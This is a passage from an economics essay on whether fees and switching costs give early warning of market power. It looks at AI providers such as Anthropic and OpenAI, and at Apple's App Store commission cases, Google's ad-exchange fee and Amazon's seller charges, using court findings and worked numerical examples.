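Fees that do not fall when costs do would be a quicker sign, but a fall in price is weak evidence of competition. In the earlier example, suppose the cost of running the assistant drops from $4 to $2 per user while businesses still pay $6. A monopolist's most profitable price for users falls from $4 to $3, so even a company with no rivals passes on half of the saving. A company facing strong competition would pass on nearly all of it. To tell monopoly from competition, outsiders would need to know what the same task cost the provider before and after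 the price fell, and how much its training costs had risen.

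## The view that the ability to leave matters more than the price

Outsiders rarely have the cost figures they need to judge whether a company passes on its savings. Other writers would instead watch how easily customers can leave, because they expect leaving to become harder before the price changes.

In the earlier example of a low price followed by a high one, the first-year price was $6 whether moving cost $4 or $9, so it could not be used to predict how far the price would rise. Someone who tracked the cost of moving during the first year could have predicted the higher price before anyone paid it.

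Prices may fall even as leaving gets harder. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as competition pushes down the price of tokens, profits move to the interfaces customers' software connects to and the memory a service keeps about each customer. With caching, for example, a provider stores text it has already processed and charges much less to read it again. This saves customers money, but only if they stay.

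Some investors hope customers will find it hard to leave. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, says one of Anthropic's hurdles is to integrate so deeply into its clients that "it would be almost impossible to switch". This isn't necessarily sinister, since deep integration often makes business software useful.

### Open protocols and antimonopoly rules

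Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, expect AI models to become much alike and AI companies to compete instead through "context", meaning the conversation history, files and learned preferences that make an assistant useful to one person or project. More use adds context, which improves the answers and attracts more use. A customer who leaves has to build up that context again. When they wrote, OpenAI did not let developers read a ChatGPT user's memories through an API, even with the user's consent.

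Their remedy is open protocols, which are shared technical rules that let different companies' systems communicate, as email does. Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and anyone can use for free. It standardises how an AI application requests data and actions from outside services. Connecting 10 assistants to 20 services could take 200 separate connectors without MCP, but takes 30 adapters with it, one for each assistant and each service. A firm that changes assistants can also keep its connections.

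Moure and colleagues also want regulators to make large platforms and AI providers share users' data, including memory, with developers the user authorises. EU law already makes banks do something similar with account data. If companies still lock users in, competition authorities could treat requiring the use of a provider's own memory system as illegal tying, which means selling one product only if the customer also takes another.

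They concede that a protocol does not guarantee competition, since email and the web both run on open protocols and Google dominates email and browsers. Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025) warn in *MCP in Practice* that protocols may only move the bottleneck. OpenAI's Apps SDK, a toolkit for running other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, shows how that could happen. According to Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, the SDK worked with MCP but added poorly documented features that OpenAI did not intend for other assistants. This case turned out well, because researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic later helped propose a shared extension to MCP with similar features. O'Reilly points to Anthropic's purchase of Stainless, a startup whose software generates MCP servers, as a sign that companies can still capture rents in the layers around an open protocol.

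The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a few firms dominate several layers of the AI supply chain. They draw on rules that governments have long applied to networks and utilities. A non-discrimination rule would require a provider to offer similar customers the same terms. Separating business lines would stop a provider from competing with the businesses that depend on it.

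Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, was buying Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in the same market, creating the conflict that separation would remove. Sacra relays a Forbes report that Spellbook then moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, so it could leave without the help of any rule. The case for separation is stronger where no comparable supplier exists. Sitaraman's later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants' models with a fraction of their resources. Entry like that weakens the claim that the market for models is concentrated, but it is much weaker evidence about chips and cloud computing.

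### Four measures of the ability to leave

Suppose 100 firms each spend $100,000 a year with one AI provider, whose price and service are the same this year and next.

| Measure | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use two or more providers | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Spending that moves when a rival cuts its price by 20% | $1.5 million of $10 million (15%) | $0.8 million of $10 million (8%) |
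| Future spending already under contract | $4 million (21 weeks of sales) | $7 million (36 weeks of sales) |
| Average cost of moving data, memory and custom work | $30,000 (30% of a year's spending) | $50,000 (50%) |

Anyone tracking only the price would see no change, but the provider could now raise it much further before the average firm found it worthwhile to leave.

### How AI customers behaved in 2025 and 2026

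Many AI customers use several models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three months of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, and found that all four of the popular apps it studied used a mix. A survey by the software vendor F5, reported in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026), found that organisations use seven models on average and that 52% combine several. But seven models may come from as few as two providers. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than most.

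Customers can use several models without moving their spending between providers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious effect on rival companies' models. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than half of Claude's input price. It scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4%, but Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter. Fradkin leaves open whether the reason was quality that benchmarks miss or something like branding. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

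Customers also seem to respond weakly to price. In the OpenRouter data behind *State of AI* (2026), a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But that figure compares different models, and cheaper ones are often less capable, so it doesn't measure how usage changes when one model's price falls. Differences in capability also complicate a comparison in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only on the owner's terms, processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Some of that premium reflects the difficulty of migrating, but some reflects the performance gap, which matters a lot if a developer loses an hour to each failed task.

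Actual price cuts are better evidence. OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Sacra reports that in the week ending 18 August, Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But a million input tokens cost $0.20 on Luna and $5 on Opus 5, so Luna could process many tokens and still bring in very little money. The startup Lindy reportedly made a larger move, switching all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

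Changes in market share can make customers look more mobile than they are. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. It also estimates that enterprise AI spending grew 5.4-fold. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled. The change in shares then mostly reflects where new spending went, and Google may have lost hardly any customers.

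Woolf writes that a developer can try a new model with a toggle, and concludes that providers have "little moat", but replacing a model inside a working product is harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a live system. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost effortless. For 45%, performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model. PayPal's head of AI product said that a company that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further on its own examples, has to do so again for each new one.

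However, VentureBeat asked about any change of model, including an upgrade from the same provider. If an upgrade takes three weeks and a move to a rival takes five, only the extra two weeks tie the customer to the provider.

Moving a conversation history to another provider also has a measurable cost. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports sending identical histories of up to 200,000 tokens to DeepSeek, which had them in its cache, and to its rival Qwen, which did not. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen's uncached price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price, and Qwen split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together these factors would make the first request about 28 times as expensive, although the measured premium was lower. Yet Qwen charged about 44% less than DeepSeek did for an uncached history of that length. The only price obstacle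 to switching was therefore losing the cache discount, which a customer could regain on later requests to Qwen.

Anthropic's prospectus covers the length of customer commitments. Many customers can leave at any time, but Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers cheaper tokens to those who sign non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, according to Sacra. Sales grew faster, so contracted revenue fell from about 12 weeks' worth of sales to under 11. The total may understate commitments because US accounting rules let companies exclude contracts of a year or less.

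*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%. This ratio compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. It gives almost no information about whether they can leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. If four have since left and the other six now spend $1,500 each, retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers are gone.

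### The cellophane fallacy

In 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled for the chemical company du Pont, which made almost three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. The court reasoned that buyers readily switched between cellophane and other flexible wrapping, and cellophane had less than a fifth of that wider market. Critics replied that a monopolist keeps raising its price until a further rise would drive too many customers away, so its customers look ready to leave because the price is already high. Economists call the court's mistake the cellophane fallacy.

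The earlier assistant costs $4 a month per user to run, would have 1,000 users if it were free and loses 100 users for every dollar added to its price. In this example, it has no advertisers.

| | Price equal to cost | Most profitable price |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $4 | $7 |
| Users | 600 | 300 |
| Users lost if the price rises by 10% | 40 (7%) | 70 (23%) |

The same people with the same alternatives look more than three times as ready to leave at the monopoly price.

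*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and about 14% said they would stop using AI tools. If it cost $8 to serve a $20 subscriber, raising the price to $25 would increase profit only if fewer than 29% left, so these answers suggest it would reduce profit. That could be because competition is holding the price down or because $20 is already the most profitable price, and the survey doesn't show which. The sample is also small, and people don't always do what they say they would.

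Customers' readiness to leave is reassuring when the price is close to cost, and much less so when it is far above. Kahn reports that serving customers' tokens cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so the fallacy could apply. But Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, and it made an operating loss. Anthropic and OpenAI also answered each other's price cuts through the summer, which looks more like rivalry than a settled monopoly price, although falling costs explain part of it. People who want to track only customers' ability to leave therefore still need cost figures.

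### Easy exit today and years of history tomorrow

The exit measures are also hard to define. A firm that sends 1% of its work to a rival counts as using two providers, and so perhaps does one that buys Claude from both Amazon and Anthropic. Cloud companies have posted fees for moving data out, but nobody posts the cost of adapting software to another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that regulators investigate whether experience with one model lowers the cost of adapting only to others in the same family, which customers often learn only by switching.

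Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 also comes from businesses and developers, who usually keep their own data and send the model what it needs, whereas a consumer's assistant stores the user's history itself. Suppose 40% of people use two assistants in both 2026 and 2029, but by 2029 the second one handles one question in fifty because only the main one has information about their health, work and family. Leaving would have become much harder, even though the share of people using two providers had not changed.

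A right to export data may do little to help users leave. Moure and colleagues note that European portability rules cover what users provide and what a service observes, but typically exclude what it infers, and an assistant's memory consists partly of inferences. Researchers could test how easily users can switch more directly by asking volunteers to export everything they can, load it into a rival assistant and put the same hundred everyday questions to both. If the gap between the answers widened from year to year, users would be losing the ability to leave, whatever the subscription cost.

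## Do commissions give warning? App stores and Amazon's marketplace

App stores and online marketplaces have charged commissions for long enough to test whether the take rate gives early warning. Apple's posted commission has been 30% since 2008. Amazon's posted commission has barely changed either, but sellers now pay a much larger share of their sales in other charges.

### Apple's 30%

Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps, and Apple kept 30% of the price of each paid one. *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment on a claim for about 36 million Apple users, describes how Apple chose that rate. Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, testified that he and his colleagues looked at other digital stores, including the computer games store Steam, which also charged 30%. He knew of no cost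 analysis. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, told developers that Apple did not intend to make money from the store and hoped the 30% would pay for running it.

The store grew far beyond what Apple expected. By January 2017 it had 2.2 million apps, and its users spent an estimated $72.3 billion in 2020. In 2011, Schiller asked Jobs by email whether Apple could reduce its share to 25% or even 20% once the store was making more than $1 billion a year in profit, but the headline rate stayed at 30%.

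In 2016 Apple cut its commission to 15% on subscriptions after their first year, and in 2021 it extended that rate to developers earning up to $1 million a year. An economist working for the claimants estimated that Apple's commission averaged 25.2% between October 2015 and November 2024. Developers also buy advertising in the store's search results, but that brought Apple only about $500 million in 2018, probably about 1% of what users spent. So the effective rate averaged less than 30% over the period in which the tribunal later found Apple's price excessive.

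Google Play, Google's store for Android phones, followed a similar path. It charged 30%, then introduced a 15% rate for longer-running subscriptions in 2018 and for each developer's first $1 million of annual sales in 2021. The tribunal refused to use Google Play as a benchmark because there were credible signs that Google had market power too. Comparing the two stores would have made 30% look like the normal market price.

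### A flat fee on a growing business

Suppose an app store keeps 30% of sales, and running it costs $100 million a year plus 3% of sales.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Commission at 30% | $120 million | $3 billion |
| Running costs | $112 million | $400 million |
| Operating margin | 7% | 87% |
| Commission needed to cover costs | 28% | 4% |

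In the early years, the store needs a commission of close to 30%. Later it needs only 4%, and strong competition would push the commission down towards that. A regulator waiting for the commission to rise would see no increase in either period.

Two courts have examined whether something like this happened at Apple. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. Epic's expert witness, Ned Barnes, initially estimated the App Store's operating margin at 79.6% in both the 2018 and 2019 financial years. Apple replied that it did not calculate profits for the store alone and that any division of shared costs, such as engineering, would be arbitrary.

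In her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Apple's objection and accepted that the App Store's operating margin was above 75%. She found "excessive operating margins under any normative measure" (quoted in TweakTown, *Apple's 30% App Store commission is 'supracompetitive,' court declares*). But she also wrote that the court "cannot ultimately conclude that Apple is a monopolist" (quoted in MacRumors, *Epic Games vs. Apple Judgment Allows App Store Developers to Link to*, 2021). She had defined the market as mobile game transactions, in which Apple had a little over half, and reasoned that this share and high margins did not by themselves prove illegal conduct. Her one ruling against Apple was that it broke California law by stopping developers from telling users about other ways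 to pay.

In the UK case, the claimants' accountant, Mr Dudney, calculated similar margins of 74–75% for the 2016 to 2019 financial years. He divided Apple's overheads among its products in proportion to their revenue. Apple again called the division arbitrary, but the tribunal noted that Apple's own staff had divided the costs for senior executives to use, and had reached similar results.

Another internal document, from January 2024, showed a much lower margin because it divided profit by everything users spent, including the developers' share. If a store keeps $25 of every $100 and $19 of that is profit, its profit is 76% of its own revenue but only 19% of users' spending. The tribunal called the second way of presenting the figure misleading.

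Dudney also calculated that, in the same four years, the store's margin would have been 64–68% at a 20% commission and 28–36% at 10%. Both sets of figures imply that running the store, including its share of Apple's overheads, cost about $7 for every $100 users spent. A commission of about 7% would therefore have covered those costs but left nothing for investors.

The two courts saw almost the same margin but disagreed about what it meant because they defined the market differently. The British tribunal looked at the distribution of iPhone apps, where developers had no alternative to Apple's store, and treated the high margin as consistent with dominance. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what alternatives customers have.

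### How the tribunal chose 17.5% and 10%

To estimate what Apple would have charged under competition, the tribunal looked at stores selling computer games, where developers have a choice. Epic's store charged 12%, and Microsoft's store matched that rate. Steam responded by cutting its rate to 20% for its largest developers.

Commissions at these stores suggested a competitive range of 12–20%. The tribunal thought Apple's brand and quality would let it charge more than the cheapest stores, so it raised the bottom of the range to 15% and took the midpoint, 17.5%. For payments made inside apps, it settled on 10%, the highest rate charged by Paddle, a company that handles payments for software developers. Paddle's customers pay 6–7% on average, but the tribunal chose the higher rate to allow for Apple's stronger brand.

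The tribunal described its method as "informed guesswork". The claimants' economist, Dr Singer, had modelled the competitive rates, but his results depended heavily on how much of the market Apple would keep. For in-app payments, his model gave a competitive rate of 9.1% if Apple kept half the market, 12.2% if it kept 70%, and 21.3% if it kept 90%. The tribunal treated these results as illustrations.

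Apple objected that the other stores do not supply developers with comparable tools and technology. The difference is real, but Apple gave no figure for the value of its intellectual property, although it had permission to call an expert to value it. Also, under Apple's contract with developers, their annual fee, $99 in the US, pays for the tools. One weakness of the comparison with Steam is that the tribunal could not calculate Steam's effective rate and had to rely on its headline rates, which can mislead for the same reasons as Apple's.

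### Court cases and fee cuts in 2025 and 2026

Apple said the British ruling "takes a flawed view of the thriving and competitive app economy" (ARY News, *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*). The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused it permission to appeal in November 2025, so Apple turned to the Court of Appeal. *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss* (Zekaria, 2026) reported that the hearing would take place between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027. At that hearing, the judges will consider Apple's request for permission and, if they grant it, the appeal itself (MLex, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*).

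In a July 2026 order, the Competition Appeal Tribunal formally allowed the claims but left the damages to be calculated. Apple normally does not have to pay until its appeals are over. The claimants originally sought between £1.2 billion and £2.2 billion, including interest.

In the United States, Apple responded to the 2021 order by letting developers link to their own payment pages, but charged up to 27% on the resulting purchases. The British tribunal heard that processing payments cost Apple 2–3.5%, so a developer with similar costs would pay about 30% in total and save almost nothing. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

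An appeals court upheld her contempt finding but said Apple might still be allowed to charge some commission. In an April 2026 order, reproduced in a court filing by Apple (2026), the appeals judges expected further proceedings on that question even if Apple won at the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*).

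Google is also under legal pressure. In November 2025, Google and Epic proposed a settlement of their US case that would cap Google's fees at 9% or 20%, depending on the type of purchase. In the UK, the tribunal approved a £260 million settlement between Google and app developers in September 2026 (Law360, *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). A trial over a separate claim for more than £1 billion began the next month (Law360, *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*).

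These cuts are poor evidence of competition. The British tribunal found that Apple introduced its 15% programmes either to increase revenue or in response to regulators, whereas Steam had cut its rate because a rival store opened. Apple's lower rates did not mean that developers had gained bargaining power.

### Google's 20% fee on advertising auctions

An ad exchange runs the auctions in which advertisers bid for space on websites. For many years, Google's exchange kept 20% of what advertisers paid, so a website received $8 from a $10 advertisement. In April 2025, US District Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the market for ad exchanges. Google had been able to keep its fee at 20% while rivals charged less, and she treated this as evidence of monopoly power.

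As with Apple, the fee never rose, so a warning based on fee increases would not have triggered. Comparing the fee with rivals' would have worked better, because advertising exchanges, unlike iPhone app stores, had competitors whose fees an investigator could examine.

### Amazon's rising total

Amazon charges independent sellers a commission called a referral fee, which is 15% of the price for most types of product. The fee has changed little in years. Sellers can also pay Amazon to store, pack and deliver their goods, a service called fulfilment, and to advertise them in its search results. Amazon does not publish the total value of independent sellers' sales, so outsiders have to estimate the share Amazon keeps.

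The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American advocacy group that campaigns against Amazon's market power, estimated that Amazon's share of sellers' revenue rose from 19% in 2014 to 35% in 2020 and 45% in the first half of 2023. It divided sellers' total spending on fees and advertising by an estimate of their sales. The research firm Marketplace Pulse instead used the accounts of a sample of sellers, and in 2023 it put the share above 50%, up from about 40% five years earlier. A typical seller in its analysis paid a 15% referral fee, 20–35% for fulfilment and up to 15% for advertising and promotions. The two results need not conflict, because sellers who handle their own deliveries pay Amazon less and bring down the average across all sellers.

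The rise in these estimates is too large to dismiss, but it overstates how much more Amazon charges for the same service. Suppose ten sellers each sell $100 of goods and pay a 15% referral fee, and fulfilment costs $25 per seller.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers using Amazon's fulfilment | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Referral fees | $150 | $150 |
| Fulfilment fees | $50 | $200 |
| Amazon's share of $1,000 in sales | 20% | 35% |

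Amazon's share rises by 15 percentage points even though no fee has changed. The six sellers who switched to Amazon's fulfilment no longer pay another company to deliver their goods. If that company also charged $25, they are no worse off.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in September 2023, alleges, however, that Amazon effectively requires sellers to use its fulfilment service to qualify for Prime, the membership scheme whose customers expect fast delivery. If that is right, a seller who could get the same delivery elsewhere for $18 pays $7 more to stay visible to Prime members, and only that $7 would count as extraction. An investigator would therefore need to compare Amazon's delivery charges with those of other carriers, as well as look at the total Amazon charges.

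It is harder to argue that advertising replaces something sellers used to buy elsewhere, because unpaid results once gave them some of the same visibility for free. Strauss and colleagues link Amazon's advertising business, which they put at $37.7 billion, to the company's shift from pursuing growth to a "quest for profit". They argue that competition authorities often overlook the algorithms that decide which products shoppers see. They consider a platform dominant when it can ignore much of its information about which products are best and still make a profit.

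That definition suggests a better test than advertising spending. An investigator could track sales from unpaid results over several years for products whose prices and reviews stayed about the same. If those sales fell while advertising rose, sellers were probably buying back positions that the ranking used to give them.

### Whether lower commissions reach customers

How much of a fee cut reaches customers depends partly on the seller's other costs. Suppose a music service pays $6 in royalties for each monthly subscriber. To cover the royalties, it must charge $8.57 with a 30% commission and $7.06 with a 15% commission. Competition between music services should pass much of that saving on to customers. A game developer who sells virtual coins has almost no cost per sale, so the price that brings in the most sales revenue is the best price whether the developer keeps 70% or 85% of that revenue.

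The British tribunal reasoned similarly. It expected developers with substantial costs per sale to pass on about 90% or more of a higher commission, and others perhaps none of it. Evidence from price changes was thin. When Apple cut its commission for small developers, some seem not to have reduced their prices, but a 2015 change in value added tax suggested that developers widely pass on higher charges. The tribunal settled on 50% as an average.

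The consultancy Analysis Group found that developers kept or raised their EU prices for about nine in ten products after EU rules pushed Apple to offer them lower commissions. Apple paid for the study and published it in November 2025. The result is plausible for digital goods that cost almost nothing to supply, but a count of products can mislead if a few popular apps account for most spending. The study also doesn't show whether developers spent the extra money on better apps.

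The less of Apple's commission developers pass on to users, the less Apple owes users in the Kent case. But the economist Sean Ennis is bringing a separate British claim on behalf of developers, and Apple would owe them less if they had passed on more.

Developers lose money to a high commission even when they pass little of it on to users. Low pass-through also makes consumer prices a poor warning sign. If half of a ten-point increase in commission reached users, a $10 purchase might cost about 50 cents more, and users could easily put that down to inflation.

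### What the platforms say they provide

The platforms argue that their charges pay for more than access to customers. ACT The App Association (2022), a trade group that gets much of its funding from Apple, defended the company in the US case. It said Apple competes for developers by improving the iPhone, keeping users safe and licensing software that makes apps cheap to build. It also warned that a court-ordered change to Apple's business model would hurt small developers.

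Apple argued that its control of the App Store benefited users through safety, privacy and better performance. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal concluded that Apple's restrictions were disproportionate and not necessary to deliver those benefits, according to *Related Cases*, the tribunal's summary of the judgment. For payments, an industry-wide security standard already gave users adequate protection.

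The argument about discovery is stronger. Apple's store helps users find apps, but most developers pay no commission, and those who do help to fund that service. A study that Apple supported found that the App Store facilitated more than $500 billion of commerce in 2019, and that Apple took no commission on 85% of it. That 85% included physical goods and services and in-app advertising, which are exempt.

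This choice of total can make a commission look very small. By Apple's account, developers generated $1.1 trillion in billings and sales in 2022, of which $104 billion came from digital goods and services. A 25.2% commission on the digital sales would be about $26 billion, or 2.4% of the total. But a game developer's 30% commission stays the same however much people spend through taxi apps. The 2.4% figure measures Apple's share of the commerce around the iPhone, and it doesn't show whether the developers who pay can leave.

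Apple also handles refunds, tax, fraud and subscription management when users pay inside apps. Paddle is a fairer comparison than a basic card processor because it offers many of these services too. Paddle charges at most 10%, so the services explain only part of Apple's 30%.

Amazon has a better case on delivery. It says its fulfilment service costs sellers less than comparable services from the major carriers. If so, a seller's total payments to Amazon can rise while the seller's overall costs fall. This argument doesn't apply to advertising, though advertising may help a new product reach its first customers.

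### How the take rate performs on the four tests

| Test | Headline rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes before the harm is visible | Fails: stayed flat at Apple and barely moved at Amazon | Weak: rose at Amazon while sellers were already paying more, and fell at Apple |
| Separates extraction from harmless causes | Fails | Weak: needs delivery costs and unpaid sales as well |
| Outsiders can observe it | Passes: platforms post their fees | Partly: outsiders must estimate sales or collect sellers' accounts |
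| Hard to manipulate | Fails: a platform can add other charges | Better, if the platform cannot choose which sales to count |

Apple's headline commission rate gave no advance warning, because it did not rise between 2008 and the British judgment in 2025. The tribunal also declined to say when Apple became dominant, so nobody can measure a lead time from that point.

At Amazon, an alarm set to go off when the effective rate reached ten percentage points above its 2014 level would have done so by 2020, about three years before the FTC sued. But the Institute for Local Self-Reliance did not publish its first major estimate until late 2021, which cuts the practical lead to less than two years. Sellers were already paying the higher charges by then, so the warning would have been early only for regulators.

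Comparing Apple's commission with the cost of providing the service would have given better warning. The App Store's margin was already 74% in the 2016 financial year. If Apple had published that figure soon after the year ended, outsiders would have had it more than four years before the academic Rachael Kent filed the British claim in May 2021, and about nine years before the judgment. They would still have needed a benchmark for a competitive fee, and the best one appeared only in December 2018, when Epic opened its store. That was about two and a half years before the claim, but more than three years into the period for which the tribunal found that Apple had overcharged.

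## What AI providers charge and allow the businesses that depend on them

Apple set its commission in 2008 and kept it for well over a decade, but AI providers have not settled on a rate. OpenAI introduced a commission on purchases in late 2025 and dropped it within six months.

### Merchants and the 4% fee

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. It let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants using Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, would follow. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said merchants would pay "a small fee" on each completed purchase but gave no rate. In January 2026, a Shopify spokesperson told The Information that the rate was 4%, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

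ChatGPT's 4% fee came on top of Shopify's own charges. A payments consultant told Retail Brew (2026) that small American merchants already paid about 4% to process cards, so a sale through ChatGPT would roughly double that cost. The fee was still far below Apple's 30% or Amazon's 15%. eCommerceNews explained that merchants who opted out could still appear in ChatGPT's answers with a link to their own sites, and that Google and Microsoft charged no equivalent fee in their assistants. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* interpreted those zero fees as a bid for market share that was unlikely to last.

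OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would now use their own checkouts. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that merchants had found the 4% fee too high and that the feature made mistakes. People involved in the project told Modern Retail (2026) that it didn't drive sales.

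The last explanation seems the strongest. Sellers pay Amazon much more than 4% because Amazon brings them customers, and they would probably have paid OpenAI too if it had done the same. Hardly any sellers tried it, with estimates in Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* ranging from a dozen Shopify merchants to about 30. OpenAI gave up little by stopping. Marketplace Pulse had estimated that ChatGPT might handle $5.5 billion of sales a year, and 4% of that is $220 million, or about half a percent of OpenAI's current revenue.

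In June, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, but neither company disclosed the fees. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November and takes no cut for now. The fall from 4% to zero in ten months may not be a sign of generosity, since OpenAI needs merchants more than they need it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines said it would block AI agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

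That balance could change. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set a budget and let an agent do the buying. A shop that refused to pay a fee might then lose a sale without the customer ever seeing its name.

OpenAI's promises about ranking matter more in that case, and the first version was ambiguous. It said that the fee did not influence results and that Instant Checkout items got no preference. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider price, quality, availability and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled". Suppose two shops sell the same lamp for $60, and only one has enabled the checkout and pays OpenAI $2.40 per sale. That shop could come first because buying from it is easier, which may suit the user, but the other shop would still feel pressure to pay. A researcher could measure this preference by asking an assistant for hundreds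 of products that both paying and non-paying shops sell, and counting how often the paying shop comes first when price and delivery are the same.

### Developers and the missing price list

OpenAI's first attempt at an app store, the GPT Store, opened in January 2024 and sold nothing. It distributed GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. OpenAI promised to pay builders by the end of that March. According to *OpenAI is experimenting with sharing revenue with builders in its GPT Store*, a Verge report reposted by techyes, OpenAI then announced that it was testing a payment model.

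What happened next is poorly documented. In *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Johannes asked when builders in Europe could join. Another member replied that OpenAI was not extending any revenue share to more users, and complained that it had got "content without delivering on the cashflow". This is one annoyed user's account, not a statement from OpenAI. If it is right, most builders went unpaid, and this would not have shown up in a take rate, which is calculated from sales.

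OpenAI started again in October 2025 with apps that other companies run inside ChatGPT. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) invited developers to start building before OpenAI had explained how they would earn money. In December, OpenAI allowed apps to send users to the developer's own website to buy physical goods, and said it was exploring other options. Garreffa, who writes a newsletter for app developers, found that OpenAI took no commission on these purchases and noted that developers kept everything "for now".

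This is weak evidence of what OpenAI might charge for digital goods, because Apple also exempts physical goods and its disputes with developers are about digital sales.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had more than 300 apps, but they were hard to find, and partner companies were holding back functions. In September, OpenAI let more kinds of app reach ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) described the aim as turning ChatGPT into an app store.

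Two of the September changes could make developers more dependent on OpenAI even while its commission stays at zero. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, reports that ChatGPT will suggest apps during a conversation, and that people can use their ChatGPT identity and existing AI allowance in other companies' apps. If an app uses $3 of AI a month for each user and the user's ChatGPT plan covers it, the developer saves that $3 and can charge less. But a developer who relies on this would have to pay for its own AI after leaving, and might also have to build or buy a sign-in system.

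Developers could track this themselves by counting how many of their users arrive through ChatGPT's suggestions and how many sign in only with a ChatGPT account. If enough developers pooled these figures, as Amazon sellers have done with their accounts, they would not have to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

### When the supplier is also a rival

Firms that build products on a provider's API usually pay posted prices, so a commission is a smaller risk to them than losing access or having the provider start to sell the same product.

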